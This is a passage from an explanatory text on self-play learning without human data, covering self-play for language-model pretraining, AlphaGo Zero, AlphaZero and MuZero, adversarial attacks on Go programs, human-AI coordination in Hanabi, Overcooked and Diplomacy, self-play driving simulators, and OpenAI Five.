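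The learner also became able to pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. When the task was to add two numbers, it at first repeated earlier bytes. After about four examples it got the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right too.

### Random programs and artificial grammars

Perhaps any large supply of programs would do. To check, Cowsik and colleagues trained learners on programs from the same language, but picked the instructions at random. These learners improved much more slowly. With models of about a million parameters, the losses in bits per byte were as follows (lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 byte values costs 8 bits):

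| Test data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The last row is a control, since there is nothing to learn from random bytes. The first row can be compared with guessing evenly among 96 keyboard characters, which takes about 6.6 bits per character. The self-play learner predicted web text better than that, but it had not come close to learning English.

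The generator seems to have helped by finding programs that random sampling almost never reaches. In 164 million random programs, the researchers found simple arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. Self-play, which added about a thousand new programs per round, had produced all four kinds by round 512. Data from later stages of the generator also had higher epiplexity, and fresh learners trained on it did better on text, audio and images. But nobody has shown that these sequences caused the improvement.

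Self-play did less well in a second comparison. The researchers wrote a program that generates random grammars, which are small sets of rules for building strings out of nested parts, and trained learners on the strings. These learners did better than the self-play ones on text and code, but worse on images, music, audio and speech. When people know what kind of structure a subject has, building it in can still work better than letting a learner search for it.

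People's design assumptions also shaped the self-play system more than the phrase "zero data" suggests. The researchers chose learning rates and other settings by checking the loss on web text and DNA, although the models never trained on either. They added ten instructions for patterns that are common in programs written by people, and they picked the reward after trying several on small models. When they instead rewarded the generator for the measured drop in the learner's loss, the loss on web text rose from 5.34 to 7.40 bits, though some of those runs were unstable.

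The experiments also used small models, all with fewer than 25 million parameters, and it isn't known whether the results hold for much larger ones. When a model started with self-play, ordinary training needed less data before the model stopped improving: 320 million tokens (small chunks of data) instead of 496 million for audio, and 421 million instead of 588 million for images. Most of the advantage in loss had disappeared by the end of training, and these figures don't include the computation used for self-play.

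### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model can learn into two kinds. Universal structure consists of regularities that turn up in many sorts of data, such as repetition, nesting and counting. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world or people that cannot be worked out from general structure alone, such as where the regiment slept or that the French word for dog is "chien". They write the loss as

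L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the size of the model, D_c the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u the amount of universal structure. The other letters are constants. Ordinary training text supplies both kinds at once. Self-play increases only D_u, so the term with D_c stays where it is and raises the floor.

This fits the results, but it is an interpretation. To get the power law, the researchers have to assume that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, and they didn't measure D_c and D_u separately. They conclude only that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

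The learner can also get some contingent information during the test, from the data it is predicting. It could not have known in advance that the DNA file uses only eight symbols, but it can learn this after reading a few lines. It can't learn the capital of France that way unless the passage mentions it.

The same division applies to the mistakes that people share. Even if most people expect tails after five heads, a learner can work out by computation alone, from the definition of a fair coin, that they are wrong. But if every surviving record gives the wrong date for a battle, and nothing else in the records conflicts with it, no amount of computation will reveal the error without another source.

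## How far past human play have self-taught game players gone?

The rules of Go determine which moves are best, just as the rules of noughts and crosses determine that perfect play ends in a draw. A program with enough computation therefore needs no information beyond the rules to master Go. But no computer can search every possible line of play, and people built up their knowledge of the game over thousands of years.

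Programmers had used self-play for decades in checkers, backgammon and chess before it worked for Go, but they usually added human knowledge, for example by setting the values of the pieces themselves. Earlier self-taught Go programs had reached only a weak amateur level. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and trained without any human games.

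### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, f_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. From a position s, it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps:

1. The network proposes moves through p.
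2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out continuations from the position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's preferences and v moves closer to z.

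Within a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average of the estimates v from earlier simulations that tried that move, N is the number of those simulations, P is the network's probability for the move, and C is a constant. Early on, the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the search favors moves that have had good results.

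The network trains to minimize

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where π(a) is roughly the share of simulations that chose move a. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, and the last keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorize games. The middle term has the same form as the one for copying schoolchildren at noughts and crosses. AlphaGo Zero is still learning by imitation in a sense, but it imitates its own search.

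### Why search is worth imitating

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%. A looks good because it captures some stones, but three moves later the opponent can capture a much larger group. The simulations find this reply, and A's average value settles at −0.5 while B's settles at 0.2. With C = 1, the formula gives A only about 40 of the 1,600 simulations. The network is then trained toward a probability of roughly 97% for B, up from 30%.

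The search can correct the network, even though it uses the same network to evaluate positions, because a position is often easier to judge a few moves later, for example after a capture has happened. The search also averages many estimates, which reduces random errors, and it uses the exact result whenever it reaches the end of a game. After training, the network can predict more of what the search found without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses and can look further.

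The final network was much weaker without search, with a rating of 3,055 compared with 5,185 when it used search. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

Search alone could still go wrong, because a network that consistently overvalued some shape would pass that mistake on to the search. The rules determine the game's result, z, independently of the network's evaluation, so z can expose such a mistake, but only if the mistake makes a player lose the game.

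### Against earlier programs and human examples

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it then won a match against it by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

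| Program | Started from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. AlphaGo Zero's rating is nearly 1,300 points higher. Taken literally, that gap means the best human in history would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

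These matches don't show that human data had been holding the earlier programs back, because the programs differed in other ways too. AlphaGo Zero had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, the new one added about 1,200 rating points. AlphaGo Master had the new design, but it used hand-written features as well as human games.

A cleaner comparison used a network with AlphaGo Zero's design that learned only to predict moves from human games on an online Go server. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves in a separate set of games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours, so predicting human moves more accurately isn't the same as playing better. The comparison shows that self-play beats pure imitation, but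 not that starting from human games does lasting harm. Master's rating suggests that any such harm is small compared with the gain from self-play.

A network that had never seen a human game picked the professional's move 49.0% of the time, which suggests that much of professional play reflects the game itself and not just tradition.

### Chess, shogi and unknown rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) first described AlphaZero, which runs almost the same loop on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against the chess program Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the match used a year-old version of Stockfish, gave it too little memory, and fixed its time at one minute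 per move, so it couldn't spend longer on critical positions.

DeepMind then ran a longer match with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. It scored 57%, equivalent to a lead of roughly 50 rating points. The margin was small, but Stockfish was already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero.

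At that time, Stockfish judged positions using features and weights that strong players and programmers had worked out over decades. It searched about 60 million positions per second, while AlphaZero searched only 60,000, so AlphaZero's network had learned to pick out the continuations that mattered. AlphaZero trained for chess in nine hours, though it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network too and pulled ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero.

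According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It still relied on the rules in three parts of its search: to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognize the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with learned predictions. Their program, MuZero, uses three functions:

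s⁰ = h(what the program sees), (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The first turns the current board into an internal state, s⁰. The second predicts how an imagined move aᵏ changes that state and what reward rᵏ follows. The third gives move probabilities and an expected result, as in AlphaGo Zero. Training only requires the predicted rewards, moves and results to be accurate, so the internal state doesn't have to look like a board.

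MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, it searched with a learned model instead of the real rules. Although it trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, it still did as well as a program searching with the real rules when given 10 seconds per move. The same method set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. More search helped less in Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the learned model was less accurate.

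MuZero still got information about the rules from the game software, which listed the legal moves at each real turn and gave the result at the end of the game.

### Rediscovery and invention

Much of what these programs learned was already familiar to people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues tested whether simple formulas, called probes, could predict human chess concepts such as king safety from the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network. Many concepts could be predicted, and they became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

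AlphaGo Zero likewise rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variations. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as a human beginner does, but it was slow to learn ladders, long chasing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

AlphaZero plays chess in some unorthodox ways. It gives up pieces for long-term advantages and often switches play from one side of the board to the other. It started without human rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, suspect that people rely too much on such rules and apply them in positions where they don't help.

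Some of AlphaZero's style may come from how it was trained. It gets the same reward for winning in 200 moves as in 30, so training doesn't favor faster wins. It also learned by playing a copy of itself with equal knowledge, while a human player may choose a slightly worse move to confuse a human opponent. These differences are effects of design assumptions and don't show that AlphaZero's play reflects truths about chess that people have missed.

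### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn what AlphaZero had learned. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, and looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that seemed absent from human games and that helped another AI program choose better moves. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each concept well.

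Four grandmasters took part, including Dommaraju Gukesh and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first tried puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are inferred from the reported percentages and the study's design.

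| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so easier puzzles or practice alone could explain part of the gain. The grandmasters' comments are perhaps more persuasive than their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The player who had missed it called the idea "not natural" but could explain why it worked. This suggests that people can understand at least some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas once somebody points them out.

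### Human Go after AlphaGo

After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes several studies of how these programs affected human Go players. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program of this kind appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment to test whether the software was responsible. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This makes it much less likely that players would have improved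 anyway.

Shin and colleagues also found that players' moves became more novel, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. This could mean that AI freed players to invent moves, or that they copied new moves from the software. Copying must be part of the explanation, because human moves have gradually come to agree more with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero in games from the last 300 years, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise in that agreement since 2017. If a study uses a Go program to score the quality of moves, players who copy such programs will score higher almost by definition. Still, a copied move that helps to win games is a real improvement.

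### Losing to a ring of stones

A rating as high as AlphaGo Zero's does not guarantee that a program can beat every human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play. Their program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. This tactic worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to use it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

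Self-play can leave such a gap because both players are the same network and share the same errors. If neither copy can attack a ring, a player who builds one won't lose because of it, so the result of the game doesn't correct the error. If neither copy tends to build rings, they rarely appear in training at all. A kind of position that occurred once in ten million games would have come up only about three times in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

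More search doesn't reliably help. The network's own estimates guide the search, so if they rate the ring as very likely safe, the search may not reach the capture until it is too late.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an existing adversary, after further training against KataGo's December 2023 version, won 65% of games against it, even though that version had been trained on such positions. The developers added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but another retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

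These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the extra training helped. But KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings rather than the general idea. The researchers note that people can easily handle all these shapes. The figures are for versions from 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable current programs are.

"Superhuman" describes how these programs perform against the opponents they usually meet. They play far better than people in nearly every game, but they can also make a mistake that a competent amateur would avoid. An opponent with a different aim revealed this mistake after play against copies of the same program had not.

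### What makes games suitable

The training loop depends on the exact rules of board games, which let a program compute the consequences of any move without error. Searching 20 moves ahead in chess leads to a position that could really occur, while a forecast of the economy 20 steps ahead might be worthless. A program can sometimes learn the consequences instead, as MuZero did, but MuZero had a perfect copy of the real game to learn from.

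Computers can also play games quickly. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had been a one-day laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 79,000 years.

Finally, nobody disputes who won. In Go, though, human scoring rules assume that the players finish by settling the borders of their territory, which an untrained program playing at random doesn't do. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a different scoring system that gives every final position a definite winner. Most human activities have no such scoring system. Two teachers can read the same essay and disagree about its quality, so a program that practised writing against itself would have to learn from somebody's opinion.

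Silver and colleagues also say that their approach applies most directly to two-player games in which both sides see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, the best strategy protects a player against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one. That guarantee doesn't hold in games with partners, because the best move can depend on what the partner is used to doing.

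## When does self-play without human data fail with people?

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, even an opponent who knows the strategy. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, the strategies π form an equilibrium if

V_i(π) ≥ V_i(π′_i, π_−i)

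for every player i and every alternative strategy π′_i, where V_i is player i's average reward and π_−i stands for the other players' strategies.

In two-player zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent. There may be several equilibria, but even if two players have learned different ones, each player's strategy is still safe against the other's. So AlphaZero needed no information about its future opponents. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, so a superhuman Go program can still lose to a strategy built around a ring of stones.

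*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of how this protection disappears with a partner. A program that expects 3 points against a human opponent gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake, but a program that expects 8 points with a human partner gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Two sensible players can also fail without either making a mistake, if they follow different conventions.

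### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking to each other. They score only if they choose the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

| Choice | Playing with a copy of itself | Playing with a stranger who reasons the same way |
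|---|---|---|
| One of the nine levers | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each of the ten ways to match is an equilibrium. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers at random, so two programs trained separately will match only about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the safe choice because it is the only one a stranger can tell apart from the rest, but a program trained to maximize its score with a copy of itself will never choose it.

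Hu and colleagues changed the training objective to

π* = argmax over π of E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))].

Here J is the average reward that the two players share, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game the same. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. A player who always pulls the third lever now has a partner who pulls one of the nine at random, so they earn 0.11 on average. Shuffling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so choosing it still earns 0.9. The researchers call this method other-play.

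Other-play was also tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Bots from a standard self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with bots from other runs of the same method. One bot used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score between separately trained bots to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an extra training task.

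Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play bot, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play bot, averaging 9.15. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with separately trained bots of the same design, so its score with other bots was a poor predictor of its score with people.

Other-play uses no human games, but its designers have to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that it can also fall short of the best possible result. Real levers have positions and perhaps numbers, so two people might both pull the first one because it seems the obvious choice. A program can't work out from the payoffs what happens to seem obvious to people.

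### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested how well agents trained by self-play work with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same reward. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate those players. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a group of agents.

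The self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with a model trained to imitate people. An agent that had trained with a similar model, built from separate recordings of people, did much better with that partner than the self-play agents did. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored highest in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

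In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, so they kept bumping into people who went the other way until the people gave up. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

The difference between agents was smaller with real people than with the imitation, probably because people learned to work around the agent's habits. The better agent had learned from human data how to respond to people rather than how to copy them, and the data didn't limit it to human level. In some kitchens, a person scored higher with this agent than people scored with each other.

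An agent may not need human data if it practises with enough different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

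Training partners with different conventions for scoring points still don't cover everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied group of self-play partners added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All of its partners had learned to maximize the score, so it had probably never trained with one that preferred tomatoes.

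### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe. Players write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they have to propose and accept alliances through their moves. An attack often needs a second unit's support, and the support works only if it matches the attack exactly.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was still far from an equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat DORA won about 90% of games.

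The full game has seven players. It is still zero-sum, because the players' scores always add up to 100%, but temporary alliances matter and can form in many ways. Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of a program play against six copies of another. Equal players would each score 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
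| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly at a table of DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply weak. A second run of the same training produced a program that the first couldn't play well with either. You would expect this if each run had settled on its own conventions, as in the lever game. The self-play program that started from human games did much better than DORA at a table of SearchBots, but about as badly as everyone else at a table of DORAs.

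### A penalty for straying from human play

In later work, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept human play in view throughout training. Their program, Diplodocus, assumes that each player maximizes

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

The first term is the player's expected score. In the second, τ_i is a model that imitates human players, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from it. The distance from human play is

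D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)].

Suppose people choose one move half the time and another 5% of the time. The penalty for always choosing the first is λ log 2, or 0.69λ, and the penalty for always choosing the second is λ log 20, or 3.0λ. The rarer move is therefore worth choosing only if it scores at least 2.3λ more than the common one. With λ = 0.1 that is 0.23, nearly a quarter of all the points in the game. With λ = 0.0001 it is only 0.00023, so the penalty hardly matters.

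When Diplodocus plans a move, it models players as having λ values between these two extremes, but after the first turn it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. It therefore predicts that others will play like people to varying degrees, while it chooses its own moves mainly to increase its score.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions finished first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA, which had learned from scratch, came 32nd with 13%, roughly an average player's result. The margins of error were about four percentage points for Diplodocus and larger for many of the people, so the researchers don't claim that it is better than the best humans.

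Training a program on human games first and then letting self-play run freely was not enough. In a separate test against a mixture of programs, a program trained this way scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Without the penalty, the programs' moves drifted further from human play as training went on.

### Driving without human drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) found that self-play alone can produce good drivers, even though driving also needs coordination and the results above suggest otherwise. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one neural network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a shared map. The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without seeing any recordings of human driving, then beat the best specialized systems on three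 driving benchmarks.

One of these benchmarks used 44,097 short scenes from real roads, where the other cars followed the paths human drivers had taken but adjusted their speed by a fixed rule. The network had 187 collisions. After examining them all, the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. They also report an average of over 3 million kilometres between incidents, but in that test the same network drove every car and was set to be cautious. Like the Hanabi bots' score of 23.97, that average measures how well the network performs with copies of itself.

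The network may not have seen human driving, but it got a good deal of help from human rules. Its reward included:

- a bonus for reaching its destination
- a penalty for collisions
- terms for staying in the centre of a lane and pointing along it
- penalties for running red lights or stop signs
- penalties for harsh acceleration and jerky movement

Without the reward terms for lane direction, driving on the left and driving on the right would work equally well, as long as every car chose the same side. But the designers had already chosen the side, because the map marks which way each lane runs and the training rewards cars for following it.

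Gigaflow also varied the weights of these terms from driver to driver. Some were careful, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. A driver couldn't see anyone else's weights, so the policy had to handle drivers with different habits. *SHRED* (2026) continues this approach with separate rewards, goals and physics for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, again without human demonstrations.

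### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the better-studied one had only 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 on a benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93. Its failures show which rules it needed a reward to follow, but larger systems may not fail in the same ways.

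The researchers didn't penalize passing the stop line at a stop sign, and the policy ignored stop signs unless another vehicle was coming. They did penalize crossing the stop line at a red light, but that line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and went around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the researchers and the benchmark defined a violation differently.

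Some good driving emerged without a specific reward for it. The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout and would have crashed if neither had slowed down, but they never crashed. However, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though the other car had the stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one test. The two cars had their own working convention, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

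The policy also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. It yielded to 85% of those already walking across, though usually by driving behind them rather than stopping. A collision penalty trains a driver not to hit people, but it doesn't determine who should go first.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, removed most of the hand-written rewards. Their policy got 1 point for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no other rewards. They object that Gigaflow's reward, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic, needed nine separately tuned terms. Nine terms are few compared with a traffic code, but someone still has to choose them and set their sizes.

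Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small model to imitate recorded drivers, then added a penalty for departing from it, much as in Diplomacy:

L = L_RL + λ E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)],

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The order of τ and π is reversed here, so the penalty is largest when the policy neglects something that the imitated drivers would probably do. The researchers then put each policy into 10,000 recorded scenes in which everyone else moved exactly as they had in real life.

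| Human driving used | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play led the policy to cause two-thirds fewer collisions. A policy trained by imitation on 52 days of driving still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. But the policy with 30 minutes of human data also left the road more often than the pure self-play policy, so the share of safe trips hardly changed. The stronger argument for human data may be that it made collisions less severe. The change in speed on impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the collisions that the pure self-play policy caused, compared with only 2.0% when human data was added.

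The self-play policy mostly followed sensible routes but drove much too fast. It finished in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the policies with human data. Its reward gave it no reason to take longer, and reinforcement learning usually gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. A design assumption about time therefore explains some of what looks like an alien driving convention.

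Other papers use human data in similar ways. *SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a large model of human driving, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on its map. The second method needs no recordings from the new city, but Cornelisse and colleagues count it among the methods that keep self-play close to human driving. The method could work better when the two cities share most of their driving habits.

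None of these driving experiments put the policies on the road with people. The recorded drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests couldn't react, so some drove into the policy's car from behind. In *Overcooked*, the self-play agents looked better with people than they had in simulation because people adapted to them. Drivers on a real road might likewise make room for a policy that drives oddly, but they might also misread what it was about to do.

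## What do a simulator's designers build into the agent?

A driving policy trained purely by self-play can learn only about the roads, vehicles and penalties in its simulator. The simulator's designers decide what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds, what earns a reward, which situations come up and how other people behave. Each of these design assumptions can shape the agent even if it never sees an example of human behaviour.

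### A game with 100 heroes missing

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, a self-play program called OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the program's design choices in unusual detail.

Human Dota 2 players read the game from a screen and have to click around for some of the details. OpenAI Five received all the information available to its team at once, as about 16,000 numbers at every step. The designers wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and training would have needed many times more computing power if every frame had to be drawn. They let the program act on every fourth frame, which gave it a reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds. Human reaction times measured in the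 laboratory are around 250 milliseconds.

Scripts written by people made some of the program's decisions. They bought its items, chose which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. During training, the scripts sometimes swapped in other items based on what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues note that this was the only part of the system that used data from human games.

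Dota 2 players normally choose their characters, called heroes, from a pool of 117. OpenAI Five supported only 17, so the champions it beat lost at a reduced version of the game. The restriction may not have been essential, since early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But nobody trained the larger version to championship level.

OpenAI also let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

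### Rewards for playing properly

OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, so the final result said very little about any one of them. The designers therefore added rewards for things that players generally consider good. Here are some of them:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
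| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

Destroying a barracks initially earns a larger reward than winning the game. Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6^(T/10) after T minutes, so after half an hour a barracks is worth only 6 × 0.6³ ≈ 1.3. The designers chose these values at the start, from their own knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

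The penalty for being in the wrong part of the map came from the designers' belief about good strategy. The agents had learned to move around as a group of five and fight anyone they met. The designers thought this gave up too many resources elsewhere, so they assigned heroes to particular paths and penalized them for leaving. When they later trained agents without the penalty, they found that it had made little difference.

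The other added rewards mattered more. In a small experiment, agents rewarded only for winning reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a simple hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat Team OG. The agents rewarded only for winning needed far more practice to reach the same rating as agents with the added rewards, and seemed weaker in the opening. So people's ideas about good play made learning faster, but the agents could learn a good deal without them.

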